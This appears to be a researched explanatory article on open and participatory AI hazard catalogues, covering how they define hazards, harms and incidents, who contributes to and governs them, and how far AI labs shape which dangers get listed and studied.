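# Open and participatory hazard catalogues for AI: who contributes, who is represented, and what limits the influence of labs

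## What a hazard catalogue for AI is

A hazard catalogue for artificial intelligence (AI) is a public list of ways AI systems can cause harm or already have, maintained under rules about what to include. Non-profits, universities, companies and intergovernmental bodies run these lists, and the best-known began between 2018 and 2024. Engineers consult them when deciding what to test a system for, and researchers, journalists and policymakers use them to find out what has gone wrong before.

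What a catalogue includes can influence which problems people study, test for, fund or regulate. This is known as agenda-setting. Much of the expertise needed to write entries is in labs, meaning the companies and university groups that build or study AI models. Some catalogues accept entries or corrections from outside, partly so that labs do not decide alone which dangers count. These are called open catalogues, a term that covers anything from a submission form to a seat on the board. The people who run them also disagree about what a hazard is.

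### Hazard, harm, incident, risk and flaw

Amazon once had internal software that scored job applicants' CVs. According to *Awful AI*, a list of worrying uses of AI that the user daviddao keeps on the code-sharing site GitHub, the software came to favour men. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and reportedly those of graduates of two women's colleges. Suppose another employer now uses a tool that scores CVs this way to decide whom to interview.

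A harm is what happens to a person: the chess captain loses an interview she would otherwise have had. A hazard is anything that could lead to that harm, whether or not it has done so yet. The hazards here are the tool's penalty on the word "women's" and the lopsided data from which the tool learned that penalty. They exist as soon as training ends, before any woman has applied. An incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly causes harm or nearly does, so it has a date and an affected person. The tool's rejection of the captain's CV on a Tuesday in March is an example.

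Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, so one hazard can carry very different risks. If the tool wrongly rejects one woman in every hundred (an invented rate), an employer who screens 200 women should expect two wrongful rejections, and a job site that screens 200,000 should expect 2,000. If a recruiter rereads every rejected CV, most of those women still get their interview, so the risk drops even though the penalty in the software hasn't changed.

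"Flaw" is a newer term in this field, and a broad one. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw need not have harmed anyone. For example, if an employer has a policy, even an implicit one, of treating men and women alike, a tester has found a flaw when two CVs that differ only in a word indicating gender get different scores. The paper also defines "vulnerability" the same way as "hazard", as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use the word "hazard", while security people use "vulnerability".

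These boundaries are not fully settled. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Sources disagree, for example, about near misses, such as when the recruiter pulls the captain's CV out of the reject pile in time. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), class a near miss as a hazard. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer-supported catalogue, classes it as an incident. Its two incident editors, Atherton and McGregor (2026), add in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that something independent of the system must have prevented the harm. The recruiter's intervention meets this condition, but if the tool's own fairness check had caught the error,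 the editors would usually not count it as a near miss.

### Three meanings of "hazard"

The oldest of the three definitions comes from safety engineering. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. In *AI Hazard Management*, Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023) explain why this idea needs adapting for AI. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 ties hazards to malfunction, which makes sense for brakes. One of the paper's examples is a CV screener whose intended functionality includes not discriminating by gender. A screener that discriminates because it reproduces a pattern in its training data has not malfunctioned in that way. A later automotive standard looks instead for situations in which nobody can assure the intended functionality, and Schnitzer and colleagues extend this approach to AI in general.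 They define an AI hazard as an underlying cause of a system's inability to maintain its intended functionality. For the CV screener, biased data is therefore a hazard, and so is a developer's poor choice of model.

Perset and Aranda define a hazard, for the OECD, as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". They reserve "incident" for events that lead, directly or indirectly, to actual harm, which can be harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of legal protections such as labour rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. On this reading, an employer's decision to switch on the CV tool could be a hazard, and the tool's first wrongful rejection an incident. This focus on events suits the OECD's own catalogue, the AI Incidents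 and Hazards Monitor, which collects news reports. However, the paper's clarifications say that hazards also include elements of a system's design, training and operating context, so the definition covers the engineers' meaning too.

The third meaning comes from benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium with company and university members, runs one called AILuminate that sorts chatbot responses into 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, privacy, defamation and hate. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain that testers send the chatbot 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each category, and software judges whether each response breaks the rules. For instance, a chatbot may describe a violent crime but may not encourage one. So a "hazard" here is a type of text that a chatbot should not produce. Ghosh and colleagues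 adopt the OECD's distinction between hazard, harm and risk, and say they did not develop their categories to assess the risk of actual harm.

An engineer would call the CV tool a hazard, and the OECD plausibly would too, but the AILuminate benchmark would not detect it. AILuminate tests general-purpose chatbots on a single question and answer, whereas the tool produces scores. Even for chatbots, MLCommons leaves bias out of the current version because detecting it takes a longer context or repeated interactions. Two lists could both be titled "AI hazards" and have no entry in common, so comparing their lengths would be pointless.

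### What might happen and what has happened

Some catalogues list possible harms. The largest is probably the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, which holds more than 1,700 risks taken from 74 existing frameworks and classifications. Each entry links to its source paper, with a quotation and page number. The compilers sort every risk by cause (human or AI, intentional or unintentional, before or after deployment) and into 7 domains with 24 subdomains. The CV tool would go under unfair discrimination, most likely as something an AI does unintentionally after deployment. A risk can be listed if it is described in a framework the compilers included, even if nobody has actually lost an interview because of it. IBM and FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, also keep lists of possible harms.

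Such a list works as a checklist. Schnitzer and colleagues show how, using a method borrowed from machine safety, where engineers start with a preliminary list of hazards and rule items out. A team first keeps the hazards that can arise at the current stage of development. Domain experts and data scientists then strike out those that do not apply to the product and record their reasons. Each remaining hazard gets a test and a threshold for passing it. In a trial on software that detects faults in power grids, the team struck out discriminatory data bias because the only data were voltage and current readings. For software that screens CVs, that hazard would stay on the list, and the developers would have to address it before the software screened any applicants. The value of the exercise depends heavily on the list being complete, because a team cannot rule out or test for a hazard that is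 missing from it.

Other catalogues list events. The AI Incident Database, which takes aviation as a model, records real-world failures so that people who build later systems can avoid repeating them. It uses public documents, mostly news stories. People submit these stories, which the database calls reports. An editor checks that each report describes a specific event with a harm or a credible near miss, and that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If the event is new, it gets its own incident number and a short neutral description. Ten articles about the same CV tool rejecting the same applicants would make ten reports and one incident. Atherton and McGregor stress that the database records allegations and does not judge each of them independently.

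A rule that admits only events excludes a lot of material. Two years after the database's public launch, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, described a backlog of submissions that reported a danger but no event. They began to file these as "issues". An audit that finds the penalty on "women's", with no known applicant affected, would be an issue. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, also has two types of entry, a "report" for one concrete occurrence and a "vulnerability" for a recurring failure. A single catalogue therefore often covers both what might happen and what has happened.

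Catalogues of events invite counting, and the counts mislead easily. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw total mixes together how much people use a system, how often each use does harm, and how likely anyone is to report it. Roughly:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

In the job site example, screening 200,000 women and wrongly rejecting one in a hundred causes 2,000 harms. If the press picks up one in a thousand of these, the catalogue lists two. If it lists four the next year, the total alone isn't enough to determine whether the tool got worse, the site doubled its business, or reporters became more interested.

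A single entry can also represent many harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in 2025 in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm in American users, or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries, which they estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, because a few entries were based on statements about very large numbers of users. An event catalogue still provides a minimum count of harms and enough detail about particular cases to learn from them.

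### Four degrees of openness

In the least open arrangement, the public can only read the catalogue. Lists that experts compile alone usually work this way. An early example is the AI Hazard Management list of 2023, for which Schnitzer and colleagues, at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, drew 24 hazards from the literature and reserved any extension of the list for their own future work.

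A more open catalogue lets anyone submit. The rejected chess captain could fill in a form, and an editor (a person with authority to accept, reject, merge or reword entries) would decide what to do with it. Some catalogues also let anyone propose edits. On GitHub, people do this with a pull request, a proposed change to a shared file that takes effect only when an editor accepts it. A pull request lets the captain write the entry herself or object to the wording of an old one, whereas with a form somebody else writes the entry from the information she supplies. In the most open arrangement, outsiders share in governing the catalogue by helping to set the criteria for entries, choose the categories or appoint the editors.

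The table shows how far outsiders could get in seven of the main catalogues in late 2026.

| Catalogue | Started | Operator | What one entry is | How far outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awful AI | 2018 | GitHub user daviddao | A worrying use of AI, with links to coverage | Propose edits |
| AIAAIC Repository | 2019 | AIAAIC, independent of government and industry | An incident or controversy | Submit |
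| AI Incident Database | 2020 | Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit | An incident, or an issue with no event yet | Submit; may ask to join in governing |
| AVID | 2022 | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit | One failure, or a recurring vulnerability | Propose edits |
| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | 2023 | OECD | An incident or hazard, mostly from the news | Submit |
| AI Risk Repository | 2024 | MIT AI Risk Initiative | A risk described in a published framework | Read and copy; send feedback |
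| AILuminate hazard categories | 2024 | MLCommons | A category of harmful output | Join the working group that sets the categories |

Most catalogues that people call "community" projects only let the community submit material or propose edits, and a small team decides what to accept. According to AIAAIC's *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, the form for its repository, anyone can submit, and reviewers check every submission against set criteria. AVID accepts both forms and pull requests, and its own team reviews the form submissions and fits them into the database. Outsiders do get changes accepted. Ecosyste.ms' *daviddao / awful-ai*, an index page for Awful AI, recorded 19 authors in 2024. But editors can still refuse a proposal, usually for good reasons such as duplication or a missing source.

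Even submitting a report is easier in some systems than others. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those of AI companies and security agencies, and found that only three, among them the AI Incident Database, let people report anonymously. AIAAIC asks for a real name, though it promises confidentiality. Having to give a name could matter to someone who has just lost one interview and is looking for another. The forms also range from 7 fields to 53. FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues built in response, lets a person write one report and send it to several organisations, although only a few had agreed to receive reports when it launched in 2026. It keeps no public catalogue of its own.

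Shared governance is rarer, and harder to verify from outside. The Brown Institute's *AVID* describes plans by AVID's organisers for a community-led editorial process, a community-led set of categories and a governance structure open to participation in 2023–24. The AI Incident Database invites people to take part in governance by contacting the organisation and saying what they would contribute; its board has three voting members. MLCommons's formal rules share the most control. Anyone can join its working group, which decides by consensus which hazards to test for. However, Ghosh and colleagues report that the group consisted primarily of researchers and engineers. An applicant whose CV the tool had rejected could join, but she would need to know the group existed and have time to attend its meetings.

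## The argument for opening the catalogue, and the argument against

The usual case for letting outsiders write to a hazard catalogue is a chain of five steps:

1. A list of hazards decides what people measure.
2. What people measure draws research, money and law.
3. Labs write most of the lists.
4. So labs set the agenda.
5. So people outside labs should be able to write the list too.

Some of these steps have much better evidence than others. The type of lab also matters, because a company that sells a model has different reasons for leaving a hazard out than a university group that studies the model.

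### From list to test to law

For a benchmark, the first step is true almost by definition. MLCommons's AILuminate tests chatbots only for the hazards on its list. AI companies' safety frameworks work similarly. In these public documents, a developer names the dangers it will test its models for and the precautions it will take if a model becomes capable enough to pose them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three main categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The company tests each new frontier model for these before releasing it.

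The tests available also affect which hazards get listed. OpenAI puts a danger on the list that determines its tests only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to harm, and the harm must be severe (killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage), new (impossible with the tools of 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI must also be able to measure the capability behind it, so a danger that nobody knows how to test for stays off the list. OpenAI keeps a second list for dangers that need more research, and in 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological weapons there, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Someone who adds a hazard to an open catalogue may run into the same problem, because engineers can't check for the hazard until somebody devises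 a test.

The best evidence for the second step is that lists companies wrote for themselves informed legislation within a few years. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first of these company frameworks in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research centre GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and the frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

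The evidence is thinner for research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, 2024) sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. None was specifically about multi-agent safety, meaning the dangers that arise when AI systems interact with one another. Published lists of risks have much the same gap. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) found multi-agent risks in only 7 per cent of the 74 frameworks that MIT's catalogue draws on. This is consistent with the second step, but it is equally consistent with the reverse, because the lists may have left the topic out when few people were researching it.

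### Who writes the lists

The third step holds only if "lab" includes universities and research institutes as well as companies. Of the 74 documents that Slattery and colleagues included, 59 are journal articles, conference papers or preprints (papers posted before peer review), and 15 are reports. People who write research papers mostly work at labs in this broad sense, so labs probably wrote most of these lists. But the search method favoured them. The compilers searched an index of academic papers and seven preprint servers, asked experts for suggestions, took only documents in English, and excluded any list confined to one sector or one place. They would have excluded a trade union's Spanish-language list of hazards in Madrid call centres because of its language, sector and location.

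General lists of AI risks and harms do not seem to come mainly from companies. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) compares 14 earlier lists. Five were general in scope, and they came from the OECD, a US standards agency, two research institutes and Microsoft. The 14 lists are more alike in their intended readers. Thirteen were written for AI researchers, developers, industry or policymakers, and one was written for the public. Abercrombie and colleagues complain that such lists tend to reflect the goals and biases of their creators, which would be true of a government's list as well as a company's.

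Companies control their own safety frameworks. At OpenAI, an internal group approves the description of each danger, and the leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations. The company takes feedback from academics, other experts and the US government "where appropriate". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research in fields such as AI. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls its plain meaning, and addresses the definition in California's law in a separate document.

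A company can also take a danger off its list. OpenAI used to track persuasion, the use of AI to change people's beliefs at scale. It dropped the category in 2025, saying that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the problem through usage rules and investigations of misuse. A year later, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to show how its practices match California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This document has a risk tier for "harmful manipulation", a category that also appears in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). OpenAI most likely added the tier because lawmakers had put manipulation on a list of their own. If so, a public authority changed what a lab's list covers without anyone opening a catalogue. That is a problem for the fifth step, since opening the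 list is only one possible remedy.

The CV-scoring tool that marks down the word "women's" would not meet at least two of OpenAI's five criteria, because it doesn't kill anyone and because employers could reject women before AI existed. This is a weak criticism of OpenAI, since its framework is meant for catastrophes and both OpenAI and Anthropic have other policies for lesser harms. But the omission becomes a problem if legislators or testers treat a list of catastrophes as a general list of the harms AI can cause.

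### How far labs set the research agenda

MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson on how companies came to dominate computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. In 2004, 21 per cent of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry; by 2020 it was almost 70 per cent. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author grew from 22 per cent in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose much further, from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021.

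Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading US universities. An AI model classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. After dividing the credit for joint papers, Strauss and colleagues found that the companies had produced 30 per cent of all the papers and received 60 per cent of the citations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the universities. The companies' true lead is probably larger, because the data left out an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations.

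Citations are an imperfect measure of agenda-setting, because researchers may cite a company's paper for its method without sharing its view of what is dangerous. The topics of the papers are a better measure. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and problems, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. They found these words in 4 per cent of the company papers and 6 per cent of the university papers. The gap was wide on misinformation, with 8 company papers and 53 university papers, and most of the research on bias also came from universities. The gap was narrower in the category that includes hiring and recruiting, where a paper on the CV tool would go. They found 5 company papers and 16 university papers there, or about one in 300 of all the company papers and one in 220 of all the university papers.

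These counts are rough, because a keyword search misses papers that use other words. Still, they show companies and universities both working mostly on things other than everyday harms, which doesn't support the view that companies neglect those harms while universities address them. Moving a catalogue from company researchers to professors would bring more attention to bias and misinformation, but might change little else.

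Professors may also be less independent of companies than they look. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) looked up the funding of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They could establish it for 149, and 77 of those (52 per cent) had received money from a large technology company. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics since 2015, 19 (58 per cent) had received such money. The number rose to 32 when the count included funding they received as students and past jobs at such companies.

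The same share of AI professors in general, 58 per cent, had direct funding, so companies do not seem to have singled out the ethicists. The figures also cover only who received money, not what effect it had. For the effect, Abdalla and Abdalla rely mainly on the history of tobacco. In 1954 cigarette makers set up a research committee which, under a later name, boasted in 1986 of having spent more than $130 million on nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and those in charge refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. Litigation revealed the motive. There is less evidence about technology companies, though it includes leaked Google documents in which the company's own scientists were told to "strike a positive tone". Abdalla and Abdalla say that they cannot prove intent and that four elite universities do not represent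 all of academia. The worry is reasonable, but how far company money has changed AI research is still unknown. AIAAIC refuses company money, which protects its own editors but not the researchers whose work it draws on.

### Two reasons to let outsiders in

If labs have too much influence over which hazards count, there are two separate reasons to bring in other people, and each calls for different contributors.

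One argument for opening the catalogue is that outsiders know things that labs do not. Strauss and colleagues found 6 company papers and 16 university papers on how AI systems influence people's behaviour, and none on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Meanwhile, people were suing the chatbot company Character.ai over bots that allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with them. The plaintiffs had information about a hazard that eleven of the best-resourced institutions in the field had hardly published on.

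The other reason is that people who bear a harm have a claim to name it, regardless of what they know. Abercrombie and colleagues give both reasons. They want better risk management, and they object that the public has little part in identifying and classifying harms or in the debate on governance that should follow.

For the CV tool, the first reason favours a recruiter who notices that the shortlists have no women on them, an employment lawyer with forty similar clients, or an auditor who submits pairs of CVs that differ in one word. The rejected chess captain is a poorer source, because she knows she was rejected but may not know that software was involved. The second reason puts her first because she lost the interview, even if ninety-nine other applicants have already reported the same thing.

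The two reasons also justify giving contributors different powers. If the aim is to collect information, a submission form may be enough, and it does no great harm if a few well-informed people send in most of the entries. If the aim is to respect a claim, the captain needs some say over the categories and the wording. In MIT's catalogue, her case could go under "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation" or "unequal performance across groups". The second label makes her case sound like a technical defect, and she might reasonably object to it. An expert can pass on what the captain knows, but can speak for her only if she or people like her have agreed to it.

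A process meant for affected people can easily end up recruiting experts. The Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, which Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024, brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy leaders. Its report, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), has co-authors from Google DeepMind, Meta and the French AI company Mistral as well as from universities and non-profits. It concludes that the communities most affected by AI harms have too few ways to take part, and calls for broader lists of harms. The report is mainly about AI models that anyone can download, and catalogues are a side issue. But its recommendations informed the French government's AI summit in February 2025, which shows how a group that writes about harms, in this case a group of experts, can gain access to policy.

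### Objections and replies

Open processes favour people who can take part during paid work. AIAAIC's working group on categories of harm was open to volunteers, and more than 25 answered the call from June 2023 onwards. They met at least once every two weeks and decided by rough consensus. Of the 16 authors who signed the resulting paper, 13 gave a university affiliation. The others came from Volkswagen, an Indian government telecoms body and AIAAIC itself. All the volunteers took part in a personal capacity, and nothing suggests that the group wanted to keep anybody out. But meeting that often is much easier for an academic who can count it as work than for someone who works shifts. Catalogues could pay contributors or ask less of them, and the group did seek comments from outside experts and members of the public. However, people who only comment on a draft have less influence than those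 who write it.

A related objection is that consultation without power mainly helps whoever is doing the consulting. In 2016, Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon helped found the Partnership on AI, which studies good practice and also has civil-society and academic members. Abdalla and Abdalla quote participants who concluded that the non-profits had no power in it and served "a legitimating function". Access Now, a human rights organisation, left in 2020, saying it had not found that the partnership changed member companies' attitudes. These are the views of dissatisfied participants, and others may have judged it differently. A catalogue still carries this risk, because its operator could advertise a public submission form while rejecting whatever it disliked. Giving outsiders votes would help, as would publishing each refusal with its reason, so that outsiders could check whether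 refusals follow a pattern.

Another objection, largely correct, is that labs hold the technical facts. Strauss and colleagues note that companies can see usage logs, internal reports of safety incidents, training data and the results of internal tests, while outside researchers rely on incidents reported in the press and chat logs that become public. An applicant cannot look up the penalty on the word "women's" as the vendor can, but she knows what happened to her and the vendor may not, so a good entry needs information from both. Strauss and colleagues propose that developers of high-risk systems share usage data in tiers, with small samples for verified academics, more for accredited auditors, and the power to demand anything for regulators. Without some arrangement like this, an open catalogue will contain many reports of harm but little information about the causes.

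An open form may also fail to produce the intended effect. Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, separate the properties of an open AI system from the actions people can take with it and the intended effects. Their example is a model whose licence lets anyone modify it, although most people cannot afford the computing power to do so. Their distinction is about AI models, but it applies fairly well to catalogues. Having a form that anyone may fill in is a property. The chess captain filling it in is an action, and it requires her to know that software scored her CV, that the catalogue exists and that her case belongs there. The effect would be an employer or vendor testing for the penalty and removing it. A catalogue can be open for years without leading to either the action or the effect. Paris and Rismani add that openness can decay if nobody has the money or staff to maintain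 it, which is a risk for a list run by volunteers.

Finally, Abercrombie and colleagues report that a United Nations advisory body on AI called it a "fool's errand" to draw up a comprehensive list of AI risks "for all time". They reply that a clear list is still worth having. The advisory body's objection applies to lists that are never updated. MIT's catalogue began with 43 source documents, and by December 2025 its compilers had added 31 more that people had recommended, so a list frozen at the start would soon have been out of date. This arguably favours open catalogues, which outsiders can correct. However, engineers who use a catalogue as a checklist still cannot know how much is missing, no matter how many people contribute.

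### What one would have to observe

Whether opening a catalogue works is mostly an empirical matter. For the case to hold, four things should show up in the records:

- Varied contributors. People from outside labs should write or change a substantial share of the entries. If a handful of people do most of the work, the catalogue has replaced one small group with another, though possibly a better one.
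- Different contents. An open catalogue should include hazards that the labs' own lists lack. If two lists cover the same hazards in different words, letting in outsiders has added little information.
- Reliable entries. Two people who read the same report should usually agree on whether it belongs and where. Otherwise a difference in contents could come from careless sorting.
- Use by others. Somebody outside the catalogue should change a test, a product, a research project or a rule because of an entry. Downloads and citations are weaker evidence, since people download and cite many things they never act on.

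All four matter if the reason for opening the catalogue is that outsiders know more, but the second matters much less if the reason is that people have a claim to name what harms them. The captain would still have that claim even if a lab had already listed her hazard, and a catalogue written entirely by other professionals on her behalf, without asking her, would not satisfy it.

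## Records of catalogues run by volunteers and non-profits

Volunteers and small non-profits run several of the best-known open catalogues. They publish records such as edit logs, submitter rankings and staff lists, which largely show who does the work, but their funding is harder to trace.

### Awful AI

Suppose the rejected chess captain wants Awful AI to list the tool that scored her CV. She makes her own copy of the page on GitHub, adds a row under "Discrimination" with a short description and a link to press coverage, and opens a pull request. The list's owner, daviddao, can accept the row, ask for changes, close the request or ignore it. If she doesn't want to edit the file, she can start a discussion thread and hope somebody else adds the row.

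In early 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *daviddao/awful-ai issues and pull requests*, an index of the list's proposals and discussions, showed 33 pull requests, all but one from people other than daviddao. Some only corrected spelling or links, while others proposed whole entries. daviddao's list now covers several of the systems that outsiders suggested, including a Dutch government system for detecting fraud, an automated lie detector for travellers to the EU and software that filtered PhD applications. Of the 33 requests, 26 were closed, which on GitHub can mean they were accepted or refused. The other seven were still open, six of them after about four years or more.

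Contributors have little basis for appeal if daviddao rejects their row. In about 2018 daviddao opened a thread called "Formal criteria for being awful". It drew five comments and was still open in 2025.

Pull requests show who proposed changes. To see who made them, one has to look at commits, the saved changes that make up a file's history. In mid-2024 Ecosyste.ms counted 70 commits to Awful AI by 19 authors and gave the list a "development distribution score" of 0.314. The score measures contributor concentration, meaning how much of the work the most active person does. It is 1 minus that person's share of the commits:

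0.314 = 1 − (48 ÷ 70)

One author, presumably daviddao, therefore made 48 of the 70 commits, or about 69 per cent. The other 18 authors made 22 in total, so at least 14 of them made exactly one. Ecosyste.ms also gives an average of 3.68 commits per author, which doesn't show how unevenly the commits were distributed.

The score is a rough measure because a commit can fix a typo or add ten entries, and it is credited to whoever changed the file, even if someone else had the idea. For example, one user started a thread asking for an entry on Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, and the list now has one. If daviddao added it, it counts as daviddao's work. Outsiders have probably had more influence on the contents than 31 per cent suggests, though daviddao alone decides what to accept.

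Awful AI gained only six commits between mid-2024 and March 2026, bringing its total to 76. It costs almost nothing to run, and its only visible source of money is a link for donations to daviddao. No funder is therefore in a position to pressure it, but nobody is employed to keep it up to date either. Open-source software is usually protected against a bad owner because anyone can copy it and continue without them. GitHub users have made 226 copies of Awful AI, but Ecosyste.ms found no licence for the list, so it is unclear what they may do with those copies outside GitHub.

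### AIAAIC

AIAAIC's repository is much bigger. By 2024 it held more than 1,500 incidents and issues, based on an estimated 10,000 or more news stories, court records, research papers and other reports. Reviewers decide which cases to include. Outsiders have had most influence over the next stage, sorting cases into categories.

The old categories were becoming hard to manage, partly because generative AI had brought new kinds of harm. A working group of at least 25 volunteers, formed after an open call in June 2023, set out to replace them. According to Abercrombie and colleagues, the group first surveyed about 50 people by email, mostly users of the repository, about how they used it and what it lacked. It then compared existing lists of harms, drew on human rights charters, and wrote a draft. Experts at universities, news publishers and non-governmental organisations commented on the draft.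 Finally, members sorted real cases separately, compared their answers and reworded the definitions that had caused disagreement.

The result has 69 specific harms, grouped into nine types: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. One case can have several harms, each marked as actual or potential. The chess captain's case would fit "discrimination" and also "opportunity loss", whose definition mentions securing a job. Both labels describe what happened to her, whereas a label such as "unequal performance across groups", from MIT's catalogue, describes the software. This is some evidence that different groups of people produce different wording, although nearly all the people who signed this list were academics. The list also covers harms to companies, including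 leaks of corporate strategy and damage to a firm's operations.

Abercrombie and colleagues say that their work was independent of financial support from companies or governments. Nobody seems to have paid them to write the list, but their listed employers include Volkswagen, an Indian government department and several public universities. The project took hundreds of hours, and any academic who worked on it during the working week did so on a salary that came partly from a government. The group also makes a narrower claim, that it had no money from big technology companies and is therefore "relatively independent" of them, and the listed employers don't contradict that.

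The employers had no obvious effect on the list. It includes "bodily injury", "loss of life" and "property damage", and its definition of property damage mentions vehicles, though a carmaker might prefer a catalogue that played down crashes. One Volkswagen researcher among 16 authors could not have imposed much on a group that worked by rough consensus.

Abercrombie and colleagues warn, however, that this amount of volunteer labour "may not be sustainable in the long term". *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the field as dependent on reports from citizens, volunteers to enter data and inconsistent donations. AIAAIC was still taking submissions in late 2026. It refuses company money, which removes one way labs could influence it but also the most obvious way to pay people who cannot afford to volunteer.

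### How a report gets into the AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, began the AI Incident Database in late 2018. McGregor (2026) told a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that it started as "a humble spreadsheet" (*The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). The database now has the most detailed public records of any catalogue of this kind.

Anyone can submit a report, but it needs a public source. The captain could send in a newspaper story or a lawsuit about the CV tool, but if nobody has written about her case, she has little to send. Her submission then waits in a queue, which anyone can read, until an editor files it or turns it down. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues planned to align the database's "issues", its entries for dangers that have not yet led to an event, with what the OECD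 calls hazards.

Incidents are classified after they are published, if at all. The database hosts two main sets of categories, one from CSET that sorts incidents by the harm done, and another that sorts them by the system's goals, its methods and the technical causes of failure. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the database had more than 750 incidents, of which the first set covered 214 and the second 188, roughly a quarter each. An incident can therefore be public for years before anyone classifies it, and a count by category may leave out most of the database.

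The public views in the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* include the queue of submissions, a list of reports that may have problems, a ranking of submitters and a daily calendar of each submitter's work. They do not include a view of refused submissions with the reasons for refusal. Someone who suspected the editors of rejecting a certain kind of story would have to compare the queue over time with what the editors published.

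### Who finds the incidents

The ranking of submitters allows the calculation for Awful AI to be repeated. The AI Incident Database's *About* page gave the figures for the top three submitters in July 2026. The shares below use McGregor's May total of 6,173 reports, so the shares for the top three are slightly too high.

| Submitter | Reports | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Atherton | 3,336 | 54% |
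| Anonymous | 934 | 15% |
| Khoa Lam | 417 | 7% |
| Everyone else | 1,486 | 24% |

The AI Incident Database's equivalent of Awful AI's distribution score would be about 0.46, so its work is less concentrated than Awful AI's, but one person, Atherton, still does more than half of it. He is also the lead editor. The *About* page lists him and McGregor as the two people who handle submissions, and McGregor's slides list Atherton as the only member of the editing team. So for about half the reports, the person who found the story was also one of the two people who decide what goes in. Lam, who ranks third, used to be the database's staff editor.

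"Anonymous" covers everyone who gave no name, and could include people with inside knowledge of a system, people who had suffered harm, or regular contributors who didn't sign. Anonymous reports are the largest group that did not come from a known editor. There are many other named submitters, but most are not very active. Paeth and colleagues counted 96 named submitters, including the editors, when the database had about 3,300 reports. The *About* page thanks several people for submitting large numbers of incidents, including a Google employee, a former Microsoft employee, a machine-learning specialist from a law firm and a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. None is described there as someone harmed by an AI system.

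This is a mixed result for the idea that opening a catalogue brings in varied contributors. AI companies do not write the database. Atherton has a doctorate in English and teaches in Georgetown's English department. But the database's contents depend heavily on what one person reads. His reading could bring in many kinds of expertise, since the reports that Paeth and colleagues counted came from 1,200 different websites, and journalists had done most of the original work. The database also misses whatever journalists overlook.

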